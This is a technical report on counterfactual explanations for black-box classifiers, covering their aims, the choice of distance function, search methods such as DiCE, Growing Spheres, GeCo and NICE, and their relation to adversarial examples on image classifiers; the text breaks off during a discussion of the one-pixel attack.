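# Counterfactual explanations for black-box classifiers and when people can interpret them

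## What a counterfactual explanation is and what it should achieve

A counterfactual explanation shows a person what would have had to be different for an automated decision to come out another way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its standard form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank turns down a loan applicant. The explanation is that the applicant's annual income was £30,000 and that, with £45,000, they would have got the loan.

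The program behind such a decision is a classifier. It takes in a description of a case and assigns the case to a class, here "grant" or "refuse". It is a black-box classifier if the people who deal with it cannot see its inner workings or could not follow them if they did. The applicant's whole file, as the classifier receives it, is an instance. Each named value in the file that a person can understand, such as income, debt or age, is an attribute. An image is also an instance, but its pixel values are not attributes in this sense, because people don't think about a picture one pixel at a time.

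If the classifier used only income and debt, every possible applicant would be a point on a flat chart, and the decision boundary would be the line where the decision switches from refusal to approval. Real classifiers use many more inputs, and their boundaries can be too complicated to draw, but a refused applicant is still a point on the wrong side. A counterfactual explanation describes a point on the other side. In the loan example, that point has a higher income and the same values for everything else. The applicant learns only that £45,000 is enough. She can't tell whether £41,000 would also have been enough unless she knows that the program searched for the smallest change that works.

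### From an altered instance to a sentence

Wachter and colleagues give counterfactual explanations roughly this general form: the classifier gave score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If *V* had instead taken the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, and all other variables had stayed the same, the score would have been *p*′.

A counterfactual explanation is a claim about the classifier, and it can be true even if the classifier is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues model it on a claim about belief: if *q* were false, person *S* would not believe *p*. For example, someone might think a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief even if it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, income can explain why a loan was refused even if income is a poor guide to who repays. The explanation also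 doesn't require anyone to describe how the classifier works internally, which would be complicated even for a small model. The small neural network that Wachter and colleagues built as a demonstration had 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

That demonstration also shows why two things called "counterfactual" need separate names. The network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT (the American law school entrance exam) and their race, which the data set coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. A prediction of 0 meant an average student, and the program looked for what would have to change for each student to get that prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1, an LSAT score of 39 and race 0, it returned 3.1, 34 and 0. That altered input is the counterfactual instance. It has a value for every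 input, is usually artificial, and produces the desired prediction. The counterfactual explanation is the statement given to the student, which is much shorter because it mentions only the number that changed: "With an LSAT score of 34, your predicted grade would have been average."

For another student, whose race was coded 1, the program changed both the LSAT score, from 28 to 33.5, and the race. The sentence explaining the prediction therefore has to mention both, and the student learns that the prediction depended on race. The first student's sentence doesn't mention race, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, that is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies. Some instances also can't be turned into a usable sentence. In one run the program proposed a race of 0.3, which the network can process but which means nothing to a student.

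### Possible worlds and everyday contrasts

Philosophers had long used sentences of this kind to analyse causation. According to David Lewis's 1973 account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which A happens. Wachter and colleagues adopt this idea of a closest possible world, so an explanation should ideally change as little as possible about the actual case. But philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the closeness of worlds, and a program can't search for the closest one until somebody has chosen a formula. Wachter and colleagues also allow explanations that use several different nearby worlds, which may help a person more, for instance when the closest world involves something that she cannot change.

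The psychological support comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 publications on how people explain things. Miller reports that people rarely ask only why something happened. They ask why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. They also accept one or two causes and don't expect the full list. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the answer is that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The answer leaves out the number of eyes, the kind of eyes and the number of wings, although spiders and beetles also differ in these features in Miller's table. A stinger could not be part of the answer because neither animal has one.

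There is some direct evidence that people think this way. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues that Miller describes, participants judged whether one ball had caused another to go through a gate or miss it, while a device tracked their eyes. Their gaze followed the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. Contrast also makes explaining easier. According to Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), whoever answers a "why this instead of that" question needs to know only the causes that bear on the contrast.

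Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, observe that the loan sentence fits these findings: it contrasts refusal with approval, selects one cause, and uses terms that a layperson knows. The fit is suggestive, but I would not rely on it heavily. Philosophers disagree about whether explanation needs a special contrastive theory; Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, cite David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories can handle contrasts well enough. More importantly, Miller's evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. A human explainer chooses a cause with the listener's beliefs in mind, while a program selects whatever is smallest under its formula, so they may not choose the same cause.

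### Three aims that come apart

Wachter and colleagues wanted the explanation to help a person understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different decision in future. The refused applicant may learn that her income mattered, notice that the bank has recorded it wrongly, or decide to reapply after a pay rise.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and they proposed counterfactuals partly as something companies could offer anyway. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated decision used their data. According to heise online's *ECJ: Credit rating agencies must justify decisions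 on request*, the case concerned a woman who had failed to get a ten-euro phone contract after an automated credit check, although the data the credit agency disclosed indicated very good creditworthiness. The court said that it could be appropriate to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, and that merely handing over an algorithm would not be enough. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, though the court did not make them compulsory.

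It leaves open which counterfactual the person should get, and the three jobs can call for different ones. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank's system refuses a loan. The system would have approved the same applicant if they were five to ten years younger, and also if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. If age weighed most in the decision, the first counterfactual explains the refusal, but the applicant can act only on the second, which hides the main reason.

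People who put recourse first would give the applicant the sentence about debt. In this literature, recourse means being able to get a decision reversed by doing something feasible. In the best argument for it, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano say that people make long-term plans, and can only do so if the institutions around them are regular and understandable enough to plan for (summarised in Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). Someone who knows how to turn a refusal into an approval has some control over her life that a merely well-informed person lacks.

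A counterfactual tells the applicant which attributes would have to differ for the decision to change, but not how to change them, as *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Earning $20,000 more might mean changing jobs, which might alter other attributes that the bank considers. Advice about actions requires knowledge of causes in the world, but a counterfactual contains only facts about the classifier. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes "contrastive explanations" from "consequential recommendations".

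Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also object on moral grounds that advice about what the applicant should change makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility. They compare this to a landlord who built with flammable materials, against regulations, and who tells the tenants after a fire that it would not have spread if they had kept fewer books and installed a few fountains. The statement may be true, but it is still scandalous to say. They also worry about what they call explanation hacking. A single decision can have thousands of valid counterfactuals, and whoever chooses among them can keep looking until they find a convenient one, much as a researcher can search through data until they find a significant result.

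They therefore put understanding first and say that every decision should come with an explanation of its core reasons, to which the bank may add a recommendation if it labels it as one. They grant that any true counterfactual gives some understanding, but argue that knowing a peripheral dependency is close to trivial, like knowing that the moon has a slight pull on a falling apple. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves open how to find the core reasons. In the example they stipulate that age weighed most, whereas someone outside a black box would have to discover it. They admit that they have no method for this and that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool.

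One counterfactual will rarely help a person both get a better decision in future and contest a past one. Huang and Grote point out that recourse looks forward and needs attributes that a person can change, while a challenge looks back and often depends on attributes that she can't change, such as race or age. A person contesting a decision also doesn't always need to know the main reason for it. If a system would have hired a rejected candidate had she been of another race, all else being equal, that is enough to demand a review, even if race was far from the most important factor. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of suspect attributes, because changing race alone or gender alone might leave a rejection in place while changing both reverses it. For plain clerical errors, showing the person her file works better than a counterfactual, which exposes a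 wrong entry only if it happens to mention that entry.

### A meaning of "interpretable" that can fail

Of the three aims, only understanding determines whether an explanation is interpretable. Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. This definition is sensible, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular observer understands. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) notes that most definitions in the field are informal, and mentions a more precise one that requires users to be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently. In the rest of this report, a counterfactual explanation is interpretable if a person given it can say what the decision depended on and can predict the classifier's decision on new cases.

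Researchers can test both abilities, and people can fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the two kinds of task. In forward simulation, a person gets an explanation and an input and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation she also gets the output, and has to say what must change to turn it into another. (Some later authors use the second term differently. In the usage that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) takes from Hase and Bansal, she predicts the output for an altered input after studying the original.)

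The standard is fairly demanding when applied to the loan. The applicant can say that income mattered, and she will probably predict, correctly, that the bank would lend to someone with an identical file and an income of £47,000. That prediction relies on an assumption the explanation doesn't state, that more income never hurts an application. People have assumptions like this about income, but not about the brightness of one pixel. She can only guess what the bank would decide at an income of £38,000, and she knows almost nothing about how it would treat an applicant of a different age with different debts. An explanation of one decision can be interpretable only over some range of cases, so a test of interpretability has to specify that range.

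This is objective understanding, which is what a person can show about the model. Perceived understanding is how well they say they understand it, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that a person can feel they understand the model without grasping the real dependencies. In a study of bird pictures, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a prediction as successful when the participant picks the class that the model picked, even if the model was wrong. Someone who knows birds well can therefore name the bird correctly and fail the test. The study scores confidence separately, on a four-option scale. With the paper's own method, average confidence was 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones, so participants were more confident on average when they were correct, but they could still feel fairly sure when they were wrong.

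Liking an explanation or trusting the system is even further from understanding the decision. Browne and Swift observe that a counterfactual that identifies race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision explains the decision, even if it only gives the reader a reason to disregard the result. The reader would understand the classifier better but trust it less.

To produce an explanation that meets this standard, someone must first choose what the search may change and then search for a nearby instance that the classifier puts in the desired class. They must then check that the result is realistic and faithful to the classifier, present any changes to images or text in a readable form, and decide how much of the result to report. The explanation can be tested on people only after these steps.

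## Searching for a nearby instance of the opposite class

Suppose a bank scores each loan application with this formula and approves every application that scores above 0:

*z* = 0.1 × income (in £1,000) + 0.4 × years employed − 5

An applicant earns £30,000 and has worked for two years, so her score is 3 + 0.8 − 5 = −1.2 and the bank refuses her. She could cross the decision boundary, where the score is 0, by earning a little over £42,000, by reaching a little over five years of work, or by combining changes to both. Which of these changes is smallest depends on the distance function, the formula that measures how far a changed instance is from the original. The closest counterfactual is the valid instance at the smallest distance, where "valid" means that the classifier gives the instance the desired class.

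With two attributes and a formula this simple, a person can find the answer by hand. Most real classifiers have no formula that someone could rearrange this way, so a program has to search.

### What the search minimises

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered instance *x*′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the original instance, *f*(*x*′) is the classifier's score for the altered one, and *y*′ is the target score. The first term penalizes the difference between these two scores, which is squared so that a large difference is penalized much more than a small one. The second term, *d*(*x*, *x*′), is the distance between the two instances, so it penalizes changes to the original. The number λ sets how heavily the first penalty counts relative to the second.

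The search resembles training a classifier, except that the program adjusts the input while holding the weights fixed, rather than adjusting the weights to fit the data. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser capable of training the classifier seems to work, and they use a standard one called ADAM. At each step, ADAM computes the gradient, which shows how a slight change in each input would affect the sum, and then moves every input a little in the direction that lowers the sum.

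Formally, the search minimises over *x*′ while maximising over λ. A large enough λ gives any candidate that misses the target, even slightly, a very large penalty, so only candidates that hit the target remain. In practice, the program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

In the loan example, a candidate can score close to the target and still be refused. Take *z* as the score and 0 as the target, and let £10,000 of income count as one unit of distance. With λ = 1, the best income is £37,000, which scores −0.5. With λ = 10 it is £41,500, and with λ = 100 it is £41,950. The bank would refuse all three. The search stops at a score of −1/(2λ), because the squared penalty flattens out near the target while each further pound of income adds the same distance. (If λ is below about 0.42, no increase in income reduces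 the penalty enough to offset the added distance, so the program returns the applicant unchanged.) Aiming slightly past the boundary can prevent these refusals. With a target of 0.1 and λ = 10, the best income is £42,500, which scores 0.05, and the bank approves. Even with that target, any λ of 5 or less would fail. A program should therefore always check the classifier's decision on the final candidate.

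The term that λ multiplies can also differ between papers, which matters when comparing their settings. In *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem multiply the distance by λ, so a larger λ keeps the counterfactual closer to the original instance.

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search several times from random values of *x*′ and keep the best result. Restarts are unnecessary in the loan problem, which has only one minimum, but a neural network can produce many. Restarts make finding the lowest point more likely but don't guarantee it, so with a complicated classifier the applicant can't be sure that no smaller change would alter the decision.

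### How the distance function picks the attributes

Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input usually varies:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over all inputs *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD (median absolute deviation) of income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. Suppose the MAD is 10 for income (in £1,000) and 2 for years employed. Half of the people in the data then have incomes within £10,000 of the median. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less if the attribute varies a lot from person to person, and a few extremely rich applicants barely affect the MAD.

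A sum of absolute changes is an L1 distance. The familiar straight-line distance, which squares the changes before adding them, is Euclidean. The choice between them decides what the applicant hears:

| Distance function | Income at the boundary | Years employed at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| L1, weighted by MAD | £42,000 | 2 |
| Euclidean, unscaled | £30,700 | 4.8 |
| Euclidean, scaled by MAD | £37,300 | 3.2 |

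All three points lie on the same boundary of the same classifier. The L1 answer changes one attribute and the Euclidean answers change two.

The applicant needs 1.2 more points. She can get them from £12,000 of extra income, which is 1.2 MADs, or from three more years of work, which is 1.5 MADs. Under L1, each further step in an attribute adds the same distance as the one before. Getting half the points from each attribute therefore gives a distance of 1.35, and changing income alone gives the shortest distance. Under Euclidean distance, the first small step in any attribute adds almost nothing and later steps add more, so the shortest distance comes from spreading the change over every attribute that affects the score. Sparsity, meaning that few inputs change, makes an explanation short enough to say in a sentence. Most methods for making adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a classifier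 gets them wrong, instead spread small changes over many inputs.

Another defect of unscaled Euclidean distance is that the explanation depends on the units of measurement. With income in thousands of pounds, it treats one year of work as equal to £1,000, and since a year adds four times as much to the score, nearly all the change goes into years. If the bank had recorded income in pounds, the answer would have been five years of employment and practically no change in income. Scaling by the MAD removes this dependence on units.

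Scaling also makes the advice depend on how much other applicants vary, however. If the MAD for years had been 3 instead of 2, three more years would have counted as only 1 MAD, and the program would have told the applicant to stay in work for longer. The bank's formula would be the same. The advice would have changed because other applicants' careers varied more, which has nothing to do with what she would find easy or how the bank weighs her file. In addition, if more than half the people in the data share the same value, the MAD is zero and the distance formula breaks down. Yes-or-no attributes often have this problem, and later methods usually count any change in a category as 1.

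### Impossible grades and a race of 0.3

Wachter and colleagues' law-school network shows how much the distance function matters on real data. The impossible race of 0.3 came from a search that used unscaled squared Euclidean distance, and with the same distance another student got a race of −0.4. (The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and every search aimed for an average prediction.)

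Limiting race to the range 0 to 1 would rule out −0.4 but still allow 0.3. So Wachter and colleagues ran each search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the student's actual values. The table shows two of the five students, and each entry gives grade average, LSAT score and race. The actual values were 3.7, 48 and 0 for student A, and 2.4, 28.5 and 1 for student B.

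| Distance function | A, race free | A, race fixed | B, race free | B, race fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean, unscaled | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 |
| L1, weighted by MAD | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |

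Restricting race to its valid categories removed the meaningless values but, on its own, made the grade averages less realistic. Because the search could no longer change race by a fraction, it changed grade averages instead, lowering student A's to −1.6 and raising another student's from 2.7 to 8.4. LSAT scores range over tens of points and grade averages over only a few, yet the unscaled distance gives a one-point change in either the same weight. Scaling by the standard deviation, another measure of spread, brought the grade averages back to believable values, though they still changed slightly. With the MAD-weighted L1 distance, the grade averages stayed the same for all five students, and only the LSAT score and sometimes race had to change.

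A counterfactual with a grade average of −1.6 is accurate, since the network does give that input an average prediction, but nobody could learn much from it. The distance function therefore affects interpretability even though it has no effect on the classifier. When race was restricted to valid values, the search changed the race of both black students to white under all three distance functions. A result that holds across distance functions is better evidence about the classifier than any single counterfactual.

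Wachter and colleagues also trained a similar network to estimate the risk of diabetes in women of Pima heritage from eight inputs, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They searched for changes that would bring each woman's risk score to 0.5, using the MAD-weighted L1 distance and keeping every value within the range in the training data. A program then wrote the results as sentences. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 with a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, and another with a level of 169.5. A third sentence contains two changes, a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5.

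Wachter and colleagues compare these sentences to risk factors that doctors already use, such as a body mass index above 40. The comparison is fair in that each sentence names one or two measurements a doctor would recognise. But the sentences leave out the woman's actual levels, so she couldn't tell on her own whether her insulin would have to rise or fall.

### Several different counterfactuals

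The loan applicant might be unable to earn £12,000 more but willing to wait three years. If a program returns only the closest counterfactual, the higher income, she won't learn that waiting would also work. Restarting the search from random points sometimes finds the second option, since different runs can end in different local minima, but ten restarts can also all return the same answer.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a program called DiCE that searches for a whole set at once. It minimises

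average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × det(**K**)

The last term rewards variety. **K** is a square table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and the entry for any pair is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(**K**), is close to zero when two counterfactuals are nearly the same. For two counterfactuals, it equals 1 − *a*², where *a* is the entry for the pair.

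In the loan example, suppose one counterfactual has an income of £43,000 and unchanged years, and another has unchanged income and 5.5 years. DiCE averages the MAD-scaled changes over the attributes, so the two are 1.525 apart and the determinant is about 0.84. If the second counterfactual instead had an income of £44,000 and unchanged years, the distance would be 0.05 and the determinant about 0.09. The determinant is higher for the first pair, which gives the applicant a choice of which attribute to change. The other terms keep the program from increasing variety simply by proposing huge changes.

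In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues also replace the squared miss with a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the classifier's raw score is past the boundary by a fixed margin. If the target is a probability of 1, a squared penalty keeps pushing the instance deeper into the approved region long after the decision has flipped. But the margin can also make an explanation overstate the change needed. If *z* were the raw score, the penalty would disappear only at *z* = 1, which corresponds to an income of £52,000 with unchanged years, £10,000 more than the applicant needs.

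DiCE handles sparsity after the search. It restores numerical attributes that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, as long as the classifier still predicts the opposite class. Sparsity isn't part of the formula because the number of changed attributes varies in whole steps, which gradient descent handles badly.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four data sets about income, credit and bail, with 500 cases from each. When they requested up to ten counterfactuals per case, nearly all were valid and distinct. Random restarts did as well on LendingClub loans, but on the bail data most of the ten were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original, as expected of a method that optimizes for variety. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that, with the default settings, 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals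 were valid on two credit data sets, but as few as 68% were valid on hospital triage records.

The sets can reveal things that a single answer does not. One income case was a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. In one counterfactual from DiCE, the model predicted an income above $50,000 when she had a doctorate, was self-employed and was 34. In another, it did so when she had attended professional school, worked 57 hours a week and was married. Mothilal and colleagues suspect that marriage appears because married people in the data earn more. These changes are absurd as advice, but they show what the model has learned.

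DiCE is still a common baseline. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) includes it among its baselines, which it describes as widely adopted.

### When the program sees only the classifier's answers

Wachter and colleagues' title describes explanations without opening the black box. In their method, the applicant never looks inside the classifier, but the program has to because it needs the gradients. Schleich and Zhang (2021), in *GeCo*, call such methods "gray-box" and reserve "black-box" for cases where the classifier only returns an output for each input.

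The strict case is common, because a company may offer its model only through a remote service, or the model may have no useful gradient. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, has no useful gradient. A forest's score moves in jumps, so a tiny rise in income usually doesn't change it. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, note that the best models for tabular data often include such tree ensembles. A program can still estimate a gradient by changing each input slightly and rerunning the classifier, but this takes a great many queries.

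*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduces Growing Spheres, an algorithm that samples outward from the instance instead of using gradients. It draws random points in a small ball around the instance and runs the classifier on each. If any point gets the opposite decision, the ball is too large to show where the boundary begins, so the algorithm halves its radius and samples again until none does. It then samples thin shells, moving outward, until one contains points with the opposite decision, and keeps the nearest of them. Finally, it reduces the number of changed features by repeatedly undoing the smallest remaining change, stopping when one more step would bring back the original decision.

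The method needs no training data and no knowledge of the classifier, but it is a heuristic and can miss a counterfactual that changes fewer attributes, as the loan example shows. With both attributes measured in MADs, the shells first touch the boundary near £37,300 and 3.2 years. Suppose the program finds an approved point at £37,500 and 3.3 years. The change in years is the smaller one, so the program tries undoing it, but the score falls to −0.45 and the program keeps both changes. A counterfactual that changes only income exists at just over £42,000. The clean-up can't reach it because it can only undo changes, not raise income further to make up for the lost years.

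Sampling also requires many queries to the classifier. In their experiments, Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 points per shell and made each shell 0.001 units thick. The loan boundary is 0.94 MADs away, so reaching it with those settings would take more than 900 shells and over nine million queries. Thicker shells would require fewer queries but locate the boundary less precisely.

The results can still be readable. Laugel and colleagues explained a random forest that uses 58 attributes to predict whether an article on the news site Mashable will be shared more than 1,400 times. The forest predicted that an article about the White House looking for programmers would not pass that threshold, and the algorithm reversed the prediction by changing two attributes. It added 2,016 shares to the least popular article that the piece referred to, and an average of 913 shares to the top articles for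 the piece's keywords. Across 11,893 test articles, 80% of the explanations changed nine attributes or fewer, and none changed more than 17.

Evolutionary search chooses its queries more selectively, by building on candidates that have already done well. GeCo, a program by Schleich and Zhang, starts with the original applicant and makes many copies with small random changes. It keeps the best copies, combines some of them, changes them again, and repeats this until its best candidates are all valid and a further round brings no improvement. In the loan example, the classifier refuses an applicant with an income of £36,000 and two years of work, and also one with £30,000 and four years. Combining the two gives £36,000 and four years, which scores 0.2.

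GeCo checks candidates with few changes first. It examined about 15,000 to 18,000 candidates per explanation in tests on credit-card and census data, and about 43,000 and 63,000 on two larger data sets. On a simple decision tree it took less than 300 milliseconds on average, and on the credit-card data it changed an average of only 1.27 attributes. GeCo can run faster if it also has the classifier's code, but then the classifier is no longer strictly a black box.

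### Starting from a real case

A program with access to past cases is guaranteed to find a counterfactual, unlike one that uses random sampling or evolutionary search, because it can look up someone who got the desired decision. Google's What-If Tool, for example, returns the nearest stored case that the classifier puts in another class.

That case may differ from the applicant in many ways, so Brughmans and colleagues' algorithm, NICE, uses it as a starting point. NICE finds the nearest case of the other class that the classifier got right, then copies that case's values into the applicant's file one at a time until the decision flips. At each step, it can choose the value that gives the biggest gain in score per changed attribute, the biggest gain per unit of distance, or the best gain when weighed against data plausibility, which is how well the altered file fits the data.

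Suppose the nearest approved applicant earns £44,000 and has worked for four years. Copying only the years gives a score of −0.4, and copying only the income gives 0.2. NICE copies the income and stops, so the explanation is that an income of £44,000 would have been enough. This explanation is valid and changes only one attribute, but the income is £2,000 higher than necessary because NICE only uses values from the neighbour's file.

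In return, the search always finds a counterfactual, because in the worst case it copies every value and ends up with the neighbour, whom the classifier is known to approve. It also takes little computation. Once the program has the classifier's decisions on the stored cases, it tries at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 altered files if 20 attributes differ.

Brughmans and colleagues compared ten methods on 40 data sets, with 200 cases from each, for both a neural network and a random forest. They gave every method only the training data and the classifier's scores. The table shows four of the ten methods.

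| Method | Cases explained (network) | Cases explained (forest) | Average time (network) | Average time (forest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, fewest changes | 100% | 100% | 0.015 s | 0.57 s |
| What-If Tool | 100% | 100% | 0.006 s | 0.10 s |
| DiCE, without gradients | 70% | 63% | 131 s | 34 min |
| GeCo | under half | under half | 1.6 s | 6.5 s |

The inventors of NICE reported these numbers, and they ran DiCE without the gradients it was designed to use. Schleich and Zhang got quite different results. GeCo found an explanation every time on their decision tree. On a neural network, a single-pass version of DiCE was 15.5 times faster than GeCo, but it changed 5.3 attributes on average. Both sets of results can be right, since the studies used different data and classifiers, with different access to those classifiers. One paper's ranking is therefore not enough to choose a method.

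Schleich and Zhang also show how the guarantee of finding a real case can fail. They placed limits on every counterfactual, such as keeping gender the same and only allowing age to increase. Their version of the What-If Tool then found no counterfactual in 2.1% of the census cases, because no person in the stored data had both the desired outcome and allowed attributes. NICE's guarantee likewise holds only if the program may copy any value.

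MACE, a program that both papers discuss, bases its guarantee on logic instead of data. It translates the classifier into a logical formula and uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies the formula. This requires the classifier's code, and when Schleich and Zhang tried it with random forests, an explanation took 30 minutes on average.

More recent work tries to use fewer queries, which matters when a remote service charges for them or limits their number. *ACE* (2025) uses Bayesian estimation, which updates an estimate of the classifier after each query, and reports needing significantly fewer queries on data with 21 to 784 input features. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses its queries to train a stand-in that imitates the classifier near the decision boundary, and reports needing fewer queries than two rival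 methods. The stand-in can be wrong, so the program still has to check the final counterfactual against the real classifier. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does most of its work in advance by training a generator through trial and error on the classifier's outputs. The generator can then produce a batch of counterfactuals in one step.

### Software

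Mothilal and colleagues have published their code for DiCE, and Brughmans and colleagues have published theirs for NICE. Several packages collect different methods under one interface. Altmeyer and colleagues' CounterfactualExplanations.jl, for Julia, has ten methods, including Wachter and colleagues' search, DiCE and Growing Spheres. The R package described in *counterfactuals* (2023) includes NICE. Python packages include CARLA and CEML. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer used CEML to compute the explanations for an experiment with human participants in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022).

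The newest of these collections, *CEL* (2026), has 14 methods and 18 data sets and runs them all under the same conditions. According to its paper, earlier libraries are often outdated, and studies use different data splits, models and measures, which makes their results hard to compare.

Most of these tools work on tables of attributes. CFNOW, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) reviews, also accepts images and texts. It converts every input into something like a row of a table, so the same search can run on a loan file and on a photograph. The search first finds any instance that changes the decision and then improves that instance, for example by moving it closer to the original.

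## Choosing what the explanation may change: named attributes or pixels

A program can run the same search on a loan file and a photograph, but people can't interpret the two results equally well. For the loan file, it returns a higher income. For a photograph of a washing machine, it may return one that looks the same to a person but that the classifier no longer labels a washing machine. Such images are the adversarial examples mentioned earlier. Computer scientists have studied them since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, and usually treat them as a security problem.

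### One search under two names

Browne and Swift write both tasks as one problem:

find the *x*′ that minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

Here *f*(*x*′) is the class that the classifier gives the altered instance, and *y*′ is any class other than the original one. This is the same kind of problem whether *x* is a loan file or a photograph, and whether *d* is Wachter and colleagues' weighted L1 distance or the Euclidean distance used in the first paper on adversarial examples.

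The loan applicant from the previous section makes this easy to check. DeepFool is a program for attacking image classifiers, and it heads for the decision boundary by the shortest straight route. If the score *z* is a weighted sum of the inputs, as it is at this bank, DeepFool changes each input by

−*z* × (the input's weight) / (the sum of all the squared weights)

The applicant's score is −1.2, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.17. DeepFool therefore adds about £700 to her income and 2.8 years to her employment. This gives £30,700 and 4.8 years, the same counterfactual that the search with unscaled Euclidean distance found.

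Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove a general version of this. If a classifier is roughly linear around the instance, Wachter and colleagues' method can give the same answer as DeepFool or another standard attack, provided the settings match. They also ran explanation and attack methods on real tables, including census records and criminal defendants' files, and compared which attributes each method changed most. For methods of the same type, the average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means the same order. All the methods used Euclidean distance, which makes agreement more likely than if the explanation methods had used L1. Still, the attacks in this experiment changed attributes such as working hours and criminal history, and a sentence can describe those changes in terms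 anyone can read.

Browne and Swift therefore ask why the same calculation informs people when it changes named attributes but baffles them when it changes pixels. They call this gap the "explanatory divide" and look for its cause in what the changed inputs mean to a person. An applicant already knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to her, so it can't explain to her why a classifier labelled a picture "building". She would count windows or a roof as reasons, but these are patterns spread over many pixels.

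This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its case against the other possible causes. Wachter and colleagues had already described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name" and suggested two other reasons why such examples explain so little.

### Unsuitable distances and impossible images

Wachter and colleagues partly blame the distance function. They say that none of the standard work on adversarial examples used a suitable one, and that most of it favoured small changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few. Browne and Swift agree that a sparse change makes a better explanation than a diffuse one, but deny that sparsity is enough, citing an attack that changes a single pixel.

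Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let a program choose one pixel in a picture and give it any colour. The program used an evolutionary search, as GeCo does. It started with 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, and produced 400 new ones per round for up to 100 rounds, using only the probabilities that the classifier returned. The first test used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels from a version of the CIFAR-10 data set in which many images were already blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged. Changing one pixel changed the class of 64% to 73% of the pictures, depending on the network.

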